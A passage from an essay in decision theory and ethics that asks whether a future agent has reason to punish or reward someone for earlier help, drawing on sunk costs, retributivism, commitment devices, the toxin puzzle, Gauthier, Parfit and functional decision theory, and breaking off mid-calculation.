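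A further defence concerns the value of our own past. Kauppinen (2020), in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, agrees with economists that caring about truly sunk costs is irrational, even if a reputation for doing so is sometimes useful. But he counts a past investment as sunk only if nothing you can do, now or later, will make a noteworthy difference to its value for you. By this definition the price of a concert ticket is sunk, but years of work may not be.

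In one of Kauppinen's examples, Jerry, a lawyer who has recovered from addiction, has to choose between two equally worthwhile jobs, one of which would involve helping young people with drug problems. Kauppinen thinks Jerry has a reason to prefer that job, because the worst years of his life would then have taught him something he can use. In another example, Kathy, a scientist, has spent nine years campaigning successfully against the use of a company's genetically modified corn as cattle feed. Taking a job at the company would undo her achievement. Kauppinen thinks she has a reason to refuse the job, even if it is otherwise just as good for her and even if a pill would make her forget the campaign.

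Kauppinen answers the objection that the past is fixed with an observation by the philosopher Arthur Danto. Somebody in 1618 who knew everything that was happening could not have known that the Thirty Years War had begun, because whether it had begun depended on what came later. Later events changed the significance of what happened in 1618 without causing any of it. On Kauppinen's view, our lives go better when our actions contribute to worthwhile aims. Past effort also increases what is at stake, so success means more to somebody who has worked for it than to somebody who was lucky.

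In the cases of the lawyer and the scientist, their own past actions change in value. Alice's refusal was not Bob's action, and punishing her does not make it contribute to anything he was trying to do. He might learn from her refusal whom to trust, but he could do that without spending 5 to punish her. On Kauppinen's view, success would matter more to Bob if he had worked for years to bring people like Alice to justice, but only if that aim was worth pursuing. Whether it was depends on whether she deserves to be punished.

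### Punishing Alice because she deserves it

Retributivists believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer for what they did, and that this can justify punishment even if no good comes of it. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant argued that if the people of an island decided to dissolve their society and scatter across the world, they would first have to execute the last murderer in their prison. The islanders are in the same position as the chain store in its last town, because the execution could not deter future crime in a society that no longer existed.

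This gives Bob an answer to the comparison with his double. Alice may have done something wrong if she refused to help, but not if she never had the chance. Most of us accept that the past can matter in this way with promises. Bass describes a promise made to a dying person that nobody else knows about. Breaking it would harm nobody's reputation and might bring a small gain, yet most people would take such a promise especially seriously. One could try to fit this into the standard theory by treating being a promise-keeper as an asset you would lose by breaking the promise. Bass suspects a trick, because the same reasoning would justify honouring sunk costs for anyone who values being the sort of person who does so. He concludes that the standard theory is incomplete.

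Alice's inaction may not meet the conditions for deserving punishment. One condition is that it was wrong. Helping would have left her 10 worse off and Bob 100 better off, but whether she was wrong not to help depends on what those numbers stand for. Many people would say she had a duty to help if the 100 stands for saving Bob from a life of pain, but if it stands for making a comfortable life more luxurious, she was only ungenerous. The law is also cautious about punishing failures to help. German law makes it a crime not to give reasonable help in an accident or emergency, with a maximum sentence of one year in prison. English law imposes no general duty to rescue a stranger.

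Alice must also have been able to know what was at stake. Suppose an engineer discovers that a dam will fail in 50 years and tells nobody. The people whose homes it destroys can reasonably blame her, even if they had not been born when she kept quiet. She did not need to foresee that they might punish her, because she knew that somebody would be harmed. If she could not have discovered the fault, they would have no grounds to blame her, however much they lost. Likewise, Bob has no grounds to blame Alice if she could not have known that somebody like him would exist, or that her help would matter to him.

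Even so, Alice can deserve a punishment she did not foresee. Whether a state may punish her under a law it passed after she acted is a separate question, since many legal systems forbid this even when the conduct was plainly wrong.

Desert also limits how severely Bob may punish Alice, because a retributivist has to fit the penalty to the wrong. Helping would have left her 10 worse off, so an effective threat would have to make her expect a larger loss than that. Suppose refusing was a minor wrong that deserves a loss of 4. Alice would then have preferred to refuse even if she had been certain of being punished, and a penalty large enough to change her mind would be more than she deserves.

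Retributivists also disagree about what follows from desert. Some, like Kant, think it gives us a reason or even a duty to punish. Others think it only removes an objection, so that we may punish the guilty if we have some other reason to. On this weaker view, Bob may punish Alice but has no reason to spend 5 on it. The stronger view gives him a reason, but it still has to be explained why he should be the one to punish her when he is both the victim and the judge.

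Even if Bob ought to punish Alice, nothing forces him to, and he would still prefer not to because it would leave him 5 worse off. The prospect of punishment can influence Alice only if she believes he will punish her anyway.

### People who pay to punish

*Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, describes an experiment with 240 students in Zurich. The students played in groups of four, and in each round every student received 20 units of money to keep or invest in a common project. Each unit invested paid 0.4 to each of the four members, so the group received 1.6 in total but the investor lost 0.6. In six of the twelve rounds, the students could then see what the others had invested and pay to punish them. Each unit spent on punishment took three from the person punished.

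Fehr and Gächter kept the students anonymous and changed the groups after every round so that nobody met the same person twice. A student who punished somebody therefore had nothing to gain from that person's later behaviour and could not build a reputation. Even so, 84.3% of the students punished at least once, and 34.3% did so more than five times. In about three quarters of the punishments, someone who had invested more than average punished someone who had invested less than average. Investment rose over the rounds in which punishment was possible and fell over the others.

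This is good evidence that people will pay to punish someone for not contributing, with no material gain to themselves. It is weaker evidence that they do it because they think the person deserves it. Some students may have wanted to teach free riders to behave better towards the next group, which is a reason about the future even if others enjoy the benefit. Fehr and Gächter thought anger was the immediate motive, and students who read about a free rider in a hypothetical case did report strong anger. Unlike Alice, the people punished were in the same room as the punishers, under rules everybody knew, and could expect punishment when they decided how much to invest.

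The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that anger of this kind can benefit the people who feel it. He imagines a man with a $200 briefcase that a thief wants. Taking the thief to court would cost the owner $300 in lost earnings, so an owner who cared only about money would let the theft go. A thief who knows this can steal the briefcase safely. But if the owner is known to get so angry that he would go to court anyway, the thief will leave the briefcase alone, and the owner will never lose the $300.

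The temper of Frank's owner changes what he wants when the time comes, so he does not need to bind himself as Odysseus did. In the punishment version, suppose that Bob still loses 5 in material terms by punishing Alice, but is now angry enough for retaliation to be worth 8 to him. Punishing her then leaves him 3 better off than doing nothing, so backward induction predicts that he will do it. If Alice knows how angry he will be, she helps. The anger has to be real, because if Bob were only pretending, he would still lose 5 by punishing her after she refused.

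It also has to be visible. Frank thought that emotions can serve as commitments partly because they are hard to fake, and because people reveal them through their faces, voices and past behavior. A thief can learn about the owner's temper in these ways, but Alice cannot observe Bob because he does not exist yet. If he will be a human, or a government made up of humans, she can still draw on what she knows about people in general, and Fehr and Gächter's results suggest that she should take the possibility of revenge seriously. If he will be some other kind of agent, knowing about human anger may not help her much to predict what he will do.

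## The view that an agent can bind itself in advance

The owner in Frank's example keeps his briefcase because he happens to have a temper. An agent without a temper may be able to get the same effect by arranging something beforehand. To see how, suppose that Bob already exists while Alice is deciding, and can act before she does. The rest of the game stays the same.

### Why anyone would want fewer options

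The economist Robert Strotz studied people who abandon their plans even though nothing unexpected has happened. His paper *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) traces the problem to how they discount the future. Suppose a woman counts a pleasure at full value if it comes today and at half value if it comes on any later day. On Monday she compares a pleasure of 10 on Tuesday with one of 15 on Wednesday. They are worth 5 and 7.5 to her, so she plans to wait. On Tuesday they are worth 10 and 7.5, so she takes the smaller one. Strotz showed that people who discount pleasures by how far off they are will avoid such reversals only if each further day of waiting reduces the value by the same proportion.

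According to Strotz, a woman who foresees her own reversal can either plan consistently or precommit. Planning consistently means ruling out every plan she knows she will abandon and choosing the best of the others. This is backward induction applied to oneself, and it leaves her with the 10 on Tuesday. Precommitting means putting Tuesday's pleasure out of her reach, which on Monday is worth up to 2.5 to her.

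Jon Elster made Odysseus the standard example of precommitment in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Like Strotz's planner, Odysseus binds himself because he expects his preferences to change for the worse. Bob's preferences stay the same. He would gain by binding himself because Alice can respond to what he does now but won't be able to when he has to pay or punish. Schelling's negotiators are in the same position, and he argued that in bargaining, the power to bind oneself can be worth more than freedom of action. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, agree that people can badly need this power even if their values never change and they are always perfectly rational.

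### What Bob would gain

Bob got 0 under backward induction in both versions of the game. If Alice were sure he would follow through, he would get 100 in the punishment version and 80 in the reward version. He should therefore be willing to give as much as 100 for a device that binds him to the threat and as much as 80 for one that binds him to the promise. Alice ends up 10 better off with the promise but 10 worse off with the threat.

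A promise requires Bob to give something up only if it works, whereas a threat does so only if it fails. Suppose Alice is stubborn and gives in to the threat with probability *q*. The threat's expected value to Bob is then 100*q* − 5(1 − *q*), which is positive whenever *q* is greater than 1/21. So Bob can have good reason to make a threat that he expects to have to carry out.

The device does not have to be perfect. If it makes Bob pay 60% of the time, Alice gains 2 on average by helping, so she will help if she is willing to gamble. Bob then averages 88, more than if he were certain to pay.

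### Four kinds of device

An agent can bind itself by removing options, changing payoffs, handing the decision to someone else, or changing itself.

An army that burns the bridge behind it gives up the option to retreat. People often describe constitutions similarly, as a nation putting some choices beyond the reach of later majorities. Bob could build a machine that punishes Alice on a fixed date unless she has helped, and leave out the off switch. But then he couldn't stop it if he learned that Alice had been too ill to help.

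Other devices leave every option open but attach a penalty to one of them. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, mentions public announcements and money held in escrow, which a third party releases only on certain conditions. In an example from Schelling, a kidnapper would like to free his victim but is afraid that the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise not to, but has no reason to keep quiet once he is free. Schelling suggests that the victim confess to a shameful act, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, who can then expose him if he talks. Bob needs a penalty of more than 5 for sparing Alice, or more than 20 for failing to pay her.

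Odysseus also handed the decision to his crew. He told them to tie him more tightly if he begged to be let go, and he blocked their ears with wax. Bob could give 20 to a trustee, with instructions to pay Alice if she helps. To bind himself to the threat, he could hire the kind of delegate Schelling describes, who is paid only for carrying it out.

Finally, an agent can change what it will want or how it will think. Armstrong points out that agents with access to their own motives or decision algorithms could rewire themselves. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, borrows a case from Schelling in which a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees that threats no longer work on him and so has no reason to carry them out.

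Devices that rely on other people can fail if those people are willing to release Bob. Suppose he signs a contract to forfeit 30 to a neighbour if he doesn't punish a refusal, and Alice refuses. Bob would rather lose 5 by punishing her than lose 30, but the neighbour gets nothing if he punishes. They both do better if Bob pays the neighbour 2 to tear up the contract. If Alice foresees this deal, the contract will not deter her. A promise to Alice is easier to protect than a threat against her, because Bob can make the penalty for breaking the promise payable to her and she will want to hold him to it, whereas she would want him to drop the threat.

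### Whether resolve alone can bind

It would be easier for Bob just to make up his mind. Elster's account in *Ulysses and the Sirens* does not count this as self-binding, because it requires the agent to start some process in the outside world. Armstrong's account does include deciding to be a consistent person and making the effort to become one.

Parfit's hitchhiker, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), shows what an agent can lose if it can't bind itself in advance. A man's car breaks down in the desert at night, and a stranger stops. The man has no money with him but offers the stranger a large reward once they reach his home. He never does anything he expects to be worse for him, and he can't lie convincingly. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him, so he knows he won't pay. The stranger can tell, and leaves him in the desert.

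This is the reward version of the game, with the driver as Alice and the hitchhiker as Bob. The hitchhiker would gladly pay to be rescued, and both would be better off if he could convince the driver that he would pay. He fails because he will have no reason to pay once he has been rescued, and the driver correctly predicts this, not because he is dishonest. Functional decision theorists think he should pay even if he has made no commitment, because the driver's forecast depends on how he makes decisions.

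Many people would also say he should pay, but for reasons unrelated to resolve. He gave his word, and somebody saved his life. Kavka's toxin puzzle removes these reasons. You haven't promised anyone that you will drink the toxin, nobody benefits if you do, and by the time you have to drink it, you have either received the million dollars or missed your chance.

Kavka concluded that you can't form the intention just to get the million. People form intentions in response to reasons for doing the thing they intend, and here every reason is against drinking the toxin. The million gives you a reason to want the intention, but not a reason to drink. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, reached a similar impasse when he built a model to find the best course of action, because the model's solution was an irrational act that a rational player could not use.

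The philosopher David Gauthier disagrees. In his version, you must drink the toxin at eight in the morning. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he imagines that shortly before midnight you could have yourself strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a timed lock that will release the toxin at eight. If this were the only way to convince the billionaire, the million would be worth both a miserable night and a day's illness. He argues that it must then be rational simply to make up your mind to drink, since you would get the same million without the miserable night.

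His opponent can agree that making up your mind would be the better method if you could do it. But the couch works because it leaves you nothing to decide in the morning. Without it, you will wake up with the money in the bank and a glass in front of you, and you will still need a reason to drink.

Kavka had already found a moral version of the problem in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). Suppose a government can probably prevent a nuclear attack, but only by intending to retaliate against the attacker's cities. Forming that intention seems right, but acting on it after an attack would be terribly wrong, because it would kill millions of innocent people and save nobody. This conflicts with the common principle that it is wrong to intend what you know it would be wrong to do. Kavka thought the principle fails in such cases. He added that a rational and morally good leader might be unable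 to form the intention, and so might have a duty to try to become a worse person.

Other writers on deterrence draw the moral line in different places. Claire Finkelstein, in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, says that a commander may threaten an enemy with disproportionate retaliation, although retaliating that way would ordinarily be wrong. But a commander can bluff, making the threat without intending to carry it out. Frederick Kroon, in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, reports Anthony Kenny's stricter view that even being willing to retaliate against innocent people is gravely immoral, whether or not one has finally committed to doing so.

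Bob faces a smaller version of the paradox if only a penalty greater than Alice deserves would change her mind. Intending to impose that penalty might do good, and if the intention changed her mind, he would never have to act on it. But if she refused anyway, he would have been relying on an intention to treat her unjustly.

### Resolute choice and regret

Edward McClennen defends resolve in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), where he contrasts three kinds of people. Myopic choosers make plans without asking whether they will keep to them. Sophisticated choosers foresee what they will do later and plan around it, paying for devices such as ropes and contracts if they have to. Resolute choosers adopt the plan that looks best at the outset and keep to it because they adopted it. If Strotz's planner were resolute, she would wait for the 15 on Wednesday without paying anyone to restrain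 her.

McClennen argues on practical grounds that a resolute person gets the benefits of precommitment without its drawbacks. If Bob were resolute and could convince Alice of it, he would promise to pay her, receive her help, pay the 20 and end with 80. But this shows only that it would be good for Bob to be resolute. Once Alice has helped, he can have 100 by keeping his money, and he still needs a reason to take 80 by following a plan that can no longer benefit him.

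Michael Bratman, another philosopher of planning, accepts that we often have reason to keep to our plans when we no longer feel like it, but he thinks this depends on how we will feel about our choice afterwards. According to the no-regret condition in his *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998), you have reason to follow through if, when the plan is over, you would be glad you had and would regret it if you hadn't. A plan to stop after one glass of wine meets this condition if you expect to regret a second glass in the morning, however tempting it is at the time. The plan to drink the toxin doesn't, because someone who fails to drink it will wake up healthy with a million dollars and have nothing to regret.

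Bratman's condition therefore supports resisting the wine but not drinking the toxin. It doesn't support carrying out either of Bob's commitments. If he keeps the 20, he ends with 100 and, unless he feels guilty, has no regrets. If he spares Alice after a refusal, he ends with 0 and is glad not to have lost another 5. The condition can support resolve against temptation, but Bob's commitments were useful only because of their effect on Alice, and he can't regret losing an effect that has already happened.

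### Deciding to act and carrying out a plan

Arntzenius and colleagues hold that a perfectly rational agent can do badly because it has no way to bind itself. They imagine Satan offering Eve an apple in infinitely many pieces, faster and faster, so that the offers end after a finite time. In the version in Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), the first piece is half the apple and worth 1/2 to her, the next is a quarter and worth 1/4, and so on. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from the Garden of Eden, a loss of 10 for her.

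No single piece makes the difference between taking finitely many pieces and taking infinitely many. If Eve thinks that taking one piece will not affect whether she takes the others, she is always better off taking it. So she takes them all, and ends with 1 − 10 = −9. Planning to stop after the first million pieces would not help, because the next piece would still be worth taking when Satan offered it. If she could bind herself to stop there, she would have nearly the whole apple and stay in the Garden.

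Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve is not irrational. Rational people should welcome the ability to bind themselves, but lacking it is a misfortune and not a defect in their reasoning. Eve's ability to bind herself would also have to be nearly perfect. If she had even a one in ten million chance of giving in at each later offer, independently of the others, she would be certain to take infinitely many pieces. Bob can manage with an unreliable ability to bind himself because he has only one decision to control.

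Meacham points out that the ability to bind oneself could mean having extra options or having extra willpower. If Eve has extra options, she can choose an act now that takes her straight to the end of a plan. If she has extra willpower, she always does what she has planned. He argues that willpower adds nothing for agents who always choose as standard decision theory recommends. If the theory supports each step of the plan, they would have taken those steps anyway. If it doesn't, they can't carry out the plan and still be agents of that kind.

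The same is true of Bob. He needs a commitment device if he always does what will be best from then on, because resolving to pay would not be enough to make him pay. If his resolve is enough, he is not the kind of agent that backward induction assumes.

Meacham calls the idea behind the defence of Eve the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory of choice if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. A causal decision theorist could then say that Bob's missing 80 is bad luck and has no bearing on whether he reasons well. Meacham rejects the principle. He thinks it has faults similar to those of an earlier suggestion that decision theory should not be judged by its results for agents who can't randomise between their options.

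He also shows that the principle would be awkward for causal theorists. They like to point out that evidential theorists also do badly when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. But an evidential theorist who could bind herself would commit to taking one box before seeing the contents, and would get rich. By the Binding Principle, her failure when she can't bind herself would therefore no longer count against her theory. A causal theorist who could bind herself would still take both boxes whenever the prediction came too early for her commitment to affect it.

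Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, says that people who bind themselves turn their later selves into automatons. When it is time to act, the later self carries out a plan that somebody else, the earlier self, has already chosen, instead of weighing the options and choosing one box. Schwarz can therefore accept that a rational person might end up taking one box, while denying that anyone could rationally decide to. If Bob binds himself in this sense, it makes no difference whether he has a reason to pay Alice when the time comes, just as it made no difference whether Odysseus had a reason to stay on the ship.

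Schwarz also doubts that binding yourself is always wise. In a scenario he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts a million dollars in the opaque box only if she thinks you would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in this scenario, but people who have committed to taking one box in the original problem get $1,000, while those who would take both get $1,001,000. Unless you know which problem you are more likely to meet, you can't tell whether the commitment will leave you richer. Likewise, Bob would regret binding himself to punish if the next person whose help he needed helped only those who forgive.

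Being able to bind oneself in advance can leave an agent worse off. Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* describes a Newcomb problem followed by a bet on whether the predictor was right. On the form of causal decision theory he considers, people who make the two choices separately can take one box, bet that the prediction was accurate, and get $125. People who can fix both choices at once can't rationally settle on that plan, because if the predictor expected it, they would do better to take both boxes and bet that the prediction was wrong. They end up tossing a coin, so the predictor is only 50% likely to fill the box, and they get $75 on average.

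### Gauthier's test

Gauthier wants follow-through to be a real decision that the agent makes for a reason. He imagines two neighbouring farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and the other's a week later, and both would do better by harvesting together. The first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so his reputation no longer matters to him, and he doesn't care about his neighbour. Once she has helped him, returning the help will take effort and gain him nothing. She knows this, so she doesn't help, and each harvests alone.

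According to Gauthier, the farmer has misunderstood his own reasons. He wants his life to go as well as possible, but that doesn't mean he should judge each act by its later effects. He should judge ways of making decisions by all the effects of using them, including the opportunities they open up. A farmer who regards a sincere assurance as a reason to act can give one, and so gets help with his harvest. He would do even better to give a sincere assurance and then break it, but nobody can choose to do both, because being sincere requires intending to keep his word.

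Gauthier thinks that people should keep only the commitments that pass a test. The agent compares how well things will go if it does the best it can while keeping the commitment with how they would have gone if it had made no commitment. If keeping the commitment is at least as good, the agent should keep it, even if breaking it would be better still. If keeping it is worse, the commitment has turned out to be foolish, and the agent should do whatever is best from then on.

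Gauthier compares keeping a commitment with never having made it. Suppose you offer $100 for something worth that much to you, then realise that the seller would have accepted $50. Gauthier thinks you should pay the $100, because you are no worse off than if you had made no offer. If you were the sort of person who backed out whenever a cheaper offer would have worked, nobody who knew this would sell to you. But if you foolishly promise to meet someone for a trivial reason at a time when you need to prepare for an important interview, you would have been better off promising nothing, so he thinks you may break the promise.

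Bob's two commitments come out differently:

| What Bob committed himself to | Total if he follows through | Total if he had never committed himself | Total if he backs out | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying 20 if Alice helps | 80 | 0 | 100 | pay |
| Punishing Alice if she refuses | −5 | 0 | 0 | do not punish |

Bob has to keep his promise only if it has already gotten him Alice's help. If he has to carry out his threat, it has failed and gained him nothing. Drinking the toxin passes the test for the same reason as paying, because a million dollars with a day's illness is better than no money and no illness.

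Gauthier had previously defended carrying out failed threats, including nuclear ones, arguing that this was rational because it had been rational to make them. In *Assure and Threaten* he withdraws that defence. A person who makes a threat believes it is her best course of action. When it fails, she learns that she was wrong, and carrying it out would mean ignoring what she has learned. A person who has to keep a promise because the other side has done its part has not learned that making the promise was a mistake. Gauthier concludes that a rational agent can't sincerely make a one-off threat of this sort, because it knows it would not carry the threat out. So if Bob reasons as Gauthier recommends and Alice knows it, he gets 80 in the reward version and 0 in the punishment version.

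The test also rules out some useful promises. In another of Gauthier's harvest examples, helping each other has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to the first farmer and a 20% chance of being worth 0, while harvesting alone is worth 5. Helping each other is worth 6.4 to him on average, so he would like to promise his help unconditionally. But if he were unlucky, he would be worse off than if he had promised nothing, so he would not help. The only promise he can make is therefore to help if he is lucky. His neighbour would accept an unconditional promise, which is worth 10 to her, but the conditional one is worth only 8 and she can get 9 by harvesting alone, so she refuses.

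Gauthier's remedy is to commit oneself to a general policy and to compare its results with those of having no policy. Suppose Bob adopts a policy of threatening everyone whose help he needs. Nineteen people give in and one woman refuses. If he punishes her, his total is 19 × 100 − 5 = 1,895, compared with 0 if nobody would have helped without the threats. Punishing her therefore passes the test, even if she is the last person he will ever need and nobody is watching. This conclusion is stronger than the reputation models support, because the chain store's reputation could not justify a price war in the last town.

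A policy can't include what Gauthier calls apocalyptic threats. Carrying one out would harm the agent more than the entire policy could ever benefit it. He also suspects that threats would be pointless if everyone were fully rational, because the rational response to a policy of making threats may be a policy of resisting them.

### Objections to the test

Bob has the 1,900 whether or not he punishes the last person, so why should it influence his decision? Economists tell us to ignore costs we can't recover, and benefits we can't lose seem just as irrelevant.

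Parfit illustrates this objection with an example, aimed mainly at an earlier version of Gauthier's theory, on which an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is good for you to have. You and Parfit are alone on a desert island, and you try to enslave him by threatening to set off a bomb. He protects himself by becoming someone who ignores all threats. Later, in a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow you both up unless he gives you a coconut. Suppose that his disposition once saved his life, and that rescuers have just landed on the beach. He is better off on the whole for having acquired the disposition, so one version of Gauthier's theory implies that he should refuse you the coconut and die. The policy version of the 1994 test seems to imply this too. Excluding apocalyptic threats doesn't help, because without his policy he would have died even sooner.

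Another objection is to Gauthier's argument for his theory. Parfit takes him to be claiming that we should accept the theory because our lives will go better if we do. But a belief can be useful without being true. If a demon rewarded people for believing that only those called Bertie who wear pink bow ties can act rationally, they would benefit from believing this, but it would still be false. Parfit also reports Shelly Kagan's point about Gauthier's original argument, which began from the standard theory that we should do whatever is best for us. The two theories conflict, so if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false. If the standard theory is false, it doesn't matter that it implies that we should believe Gauthier's.

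Gauthier later stopped arguing from the standard theory, and in 1994 he claimed directly that ways of making decisions are rational if using them has the best overall effect. His opponents can accept that these are the best ways to make decisions and still deny that every act they lead to is rational. David Lewis agreed that it could be rational to intend nuclear retaliation as a deterrent, but denied that it would be rational to retaliate. Gauthier answered that we can't consistently accept a policy and reject the actions it requires. According to Parfit, the policy requires only the intention, and the actions are unwelcome side effects. For example, Alice helps Bob because she is confident that he will pay, and the payment itself brings Bob nothing.

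This is a strong reply, but it leaves Bob with the hitchhiker's problem. If he agrees with Lewis and Parfit that paying would be irrational, and Alice knows that he always acts rationally, she won't help him. Parfit accepts this. He thinks it may be rational for Bob to make himself trustworthy, by hypnosis if necessary, and then irrational to act that way. Gauthier thinks that a theory of rationality should not require people to get around their own reason like this. However, he admits that his own theory does not fully avoid the difficulty, because someone who follows it can't make an apocalyptic threat even when that would be the best way to prevent a disaster.

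Whichever of them is right, the test applies only to someone who has made a commitment. Gauthier says that if nothing an agent has done restricts its choice, it should do what will be best from then on. McClennen's resolute chooser likewise must have adopted a plan earlier. If Bob comes into existence only after Alice has helped him, he has given her no assurance and adopted no plan, so neither theory gives him a reason to part with the 20.

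## The view that the best policy binds without any act of commitment

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that Bob can have a reason to pay Alice without having promised or planned to pay her. On their view, a rational agent acts the way it would have wanted to commit itself to acting, even if it never had the chance to do so.

In their version of Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver wants $1,000 on arrival and can tell with 99% accuracy whether the hitchhiker is lying when he promises to pay. For the hitchhiker, being left in the desert is as bad as losing $1,000,000. If he would pay on arrival, he gets the ride 99% of the time, and his average loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,990. If he wouldn't pay, he gets the ride 1% of the time and loses $990,000 on average.

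An evidential theorist does no better here than a causal theorist. If she reached the city, she would already know that she was safe, so learning that she was about to pay would only be bad news, and she would not pay. The driver predicts that neither theorist would pay, and so leaves both in the desert.

### Choosing a policy

An updateless agent asks which policy is best and does what that policy prescribes for the situation the agent is in. The hitchhiker compares paying on arrival with keeping the money. For each policy, he supposes that his way of making decisions leads to it and works out what else would be different. The driver's forecast would change, because she bases it on a model of how he decides. He then weighs the results by the probabilities he would have given them before he knew whether she would take him. Paying comes out $979,010 ahead, so he pays.

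The hitchhiker can do the whole calculation in the city, after the ride, even though he never did it in the desert, and he needs no contract, trustee or hypnotist. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that precommitment takes foresight and planning and can use up resources, while an agent of this kind gets the same result without precommitting. Unlike Odysseus, the hitchhiker decides afresh and could keep the money, but he reaches the decision that a commitment would have forced on him.

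The strange step is that he sets aside his own rescue when he judges which policy is best. He is sure that he is in the city, but he uses that fact only to work out which part of the policy applies.

The same step leads an updateless agent to leave $1,000 behind in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, even when she can see the million. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and fills the second box after predicting that the agent will take only that box if she sees it full. An agent with that policy gets the million 99% of the time and otherwise finds the box empty and takes the $1,000, which averages $990,010. An agent who always takes both boxes gets $1,001,000 in 1% of cases and $1,000 in the rest, which averages $11,000.

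Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this problem has the same structure as the hitchhiker's. In both, someone provides a benefit worth a million only if she predicts that the agent will give up $1,000 after receiving it. They suspect that many people would pay the driver but take both boxes, because dying in the desert is easy to picture or because cheating a rescuer is wrong. They also note that an evidential theorist would pay for a blindfold in the transparent problem, because seeing the money makes her take both boxes. An updateless agent never has to pay to avoid information.

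They also argue that a theory of rational choice should recommend its own use. Causal decision theory doesn't, since it tells people to become one-boxers, but only for Newcomb problems in which the predictor hasn't yet acted. Some causal theorists accept that this is rational.

Alice's decision is over by the time Bob exists, so if he starts out as a causal decision theorist, he will never find a reason to change how he treats her. The best policy binds only agents who already reason updatelessly. Bob must therefore be such an agent from the start, or become one for reasons unrelated to Alice, and she has to know whether he will be.

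### Two changes to causal decision theory

Functional decision theory departs from causal decision theory in two ways. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses a kind of diagram to separate the two.

An ordinary causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects. In Newcomb's problem, the variables are the agent's act, the prediction and the money. A mechanised graph adds a second point for each variable, representing the mechanism that determines how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism behind the act is the agent's decision rule, which determines what she does in response to each thing she might observe. An arrow runs from this rule to the mechanism behind the prediction, because a good predictor's forecast depends on the rule.

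A causal theorist evaluates an option by imagining a different act. She takes her observations as given and holds fixed everything the act doesn't cause, including the prediction. An updateless agent imagines a different decision rule, so the prediction changes too, and she doesn't take her observations as given. MacDermott and colleagues show that she needs both of these differences. If she compared rules while taking it as given that the box was full, taking both boxes would again come out $1,000 ahead. Likewise, if Bob compares policies while taking it as given that Alice refused, punishing her only lowers his payoff by 5.

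The other departure concerns causation. Suppose an agent plays a one-off game like the robbery suspects' against a twin that runs the same source code. If she imagines changing her decision rule as a physical fact about her own machine, the twin's rule stays the same, and she would do better to defect, which in the suspects' case means confessing. If she instead imagines that the shared code leads to a different rule wherever it runs, the twin's rule changes with hers, and she would do better to cooperate by keeping quiet. MacDermott and colleagues call this second notion of causation logical.

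By combining the choices, they get six theories:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version | Game against a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Causal | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Functional, but taking observations as given | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless causal | one box | one box | defect |
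| Functional | one box | one box | cooperate |

An updateless causal theorist leaves the $1,000 behind in the transparent problem, even on an ordinary view of causation, because the agent's decision rule exists before the prediction and influences it. But Bob's rule does not exist when Alice makes her forecast, so no physical change to him could alter what she expects. Her forecast can depend on any plans already drawn up for him, but the planners control those, not Bob. For his own choice of policy to make a difference, he needs the logical notion of causation too, or an evidential theory.

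The graphs also clarify what Alice has to predict. In the transparent problem, an agent could decide to take one box if the million is missing and both if it is there, and so falsify any prediction of what the agent will do. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing the box full. Alice likewise has to predict what Bob would do if she refused, because a prediction that he will not punish her would come true even if she helped out of fear of him.

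### How accurate Alice has to be

Suppose Alice predicts Bob's policy correctly with probability *a*, whichever policy he has, and helps only if she predicts he would punish a refusal. If his policy is to punish, she helps with probability *a*, which brings him 100. Otherwise she refuses, and punishing her loses him 5, so the policy is worth 100*a* − 5(1 − *a*). If his policy is never to punish, he gets her help only when she wrongly expects punishment, so it is worth 100(1 − *a*). Punishing is better if *a* is greater than 105/205, or about 0.51.

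| Alice's accuracy | Punish refusals | Never punish |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5 | 50 |
| 60% | 58 | 40 |
| 90% | 89.5 | 10 |
| 99% | 98.95 | 1 |

The threshold is barely above chance because Bob loses so little by punishing compared with what her help is worth. If he lost 100 by punishing, *a* would have to be greater than two thirds. In the reward version, Bob pays 20 every time the promise works, so a policy of paying is worth 80*a*. A policy of never paying is worth 100(1 − *a*), so paying is better if *a* is greater than about 0.56.

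All this assumes that Alice's forecast affects what she does, which it may not. With her payoffs, she helps whenever she thinks punishment is more than 20% likely. Suppose her forecasts are 60% accurate and she starts out thinking Bob's two policies are equally likely. Even when she forecasts that he won't punish her, she thinks there is a 40% chance that he will, so she helps. Bob gets his 100 with either policy. Her forecasts would have to be more than 80% accurate to change what she does.

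Bob therefore needs to know how far her choice depends on his policy. Let *h* be the probability that she helps if he is a punisher, and *k* the probability that she helps if he isn't. Punishing is the better policy if

100(*h* − *k*) > 5(1 − *h*)

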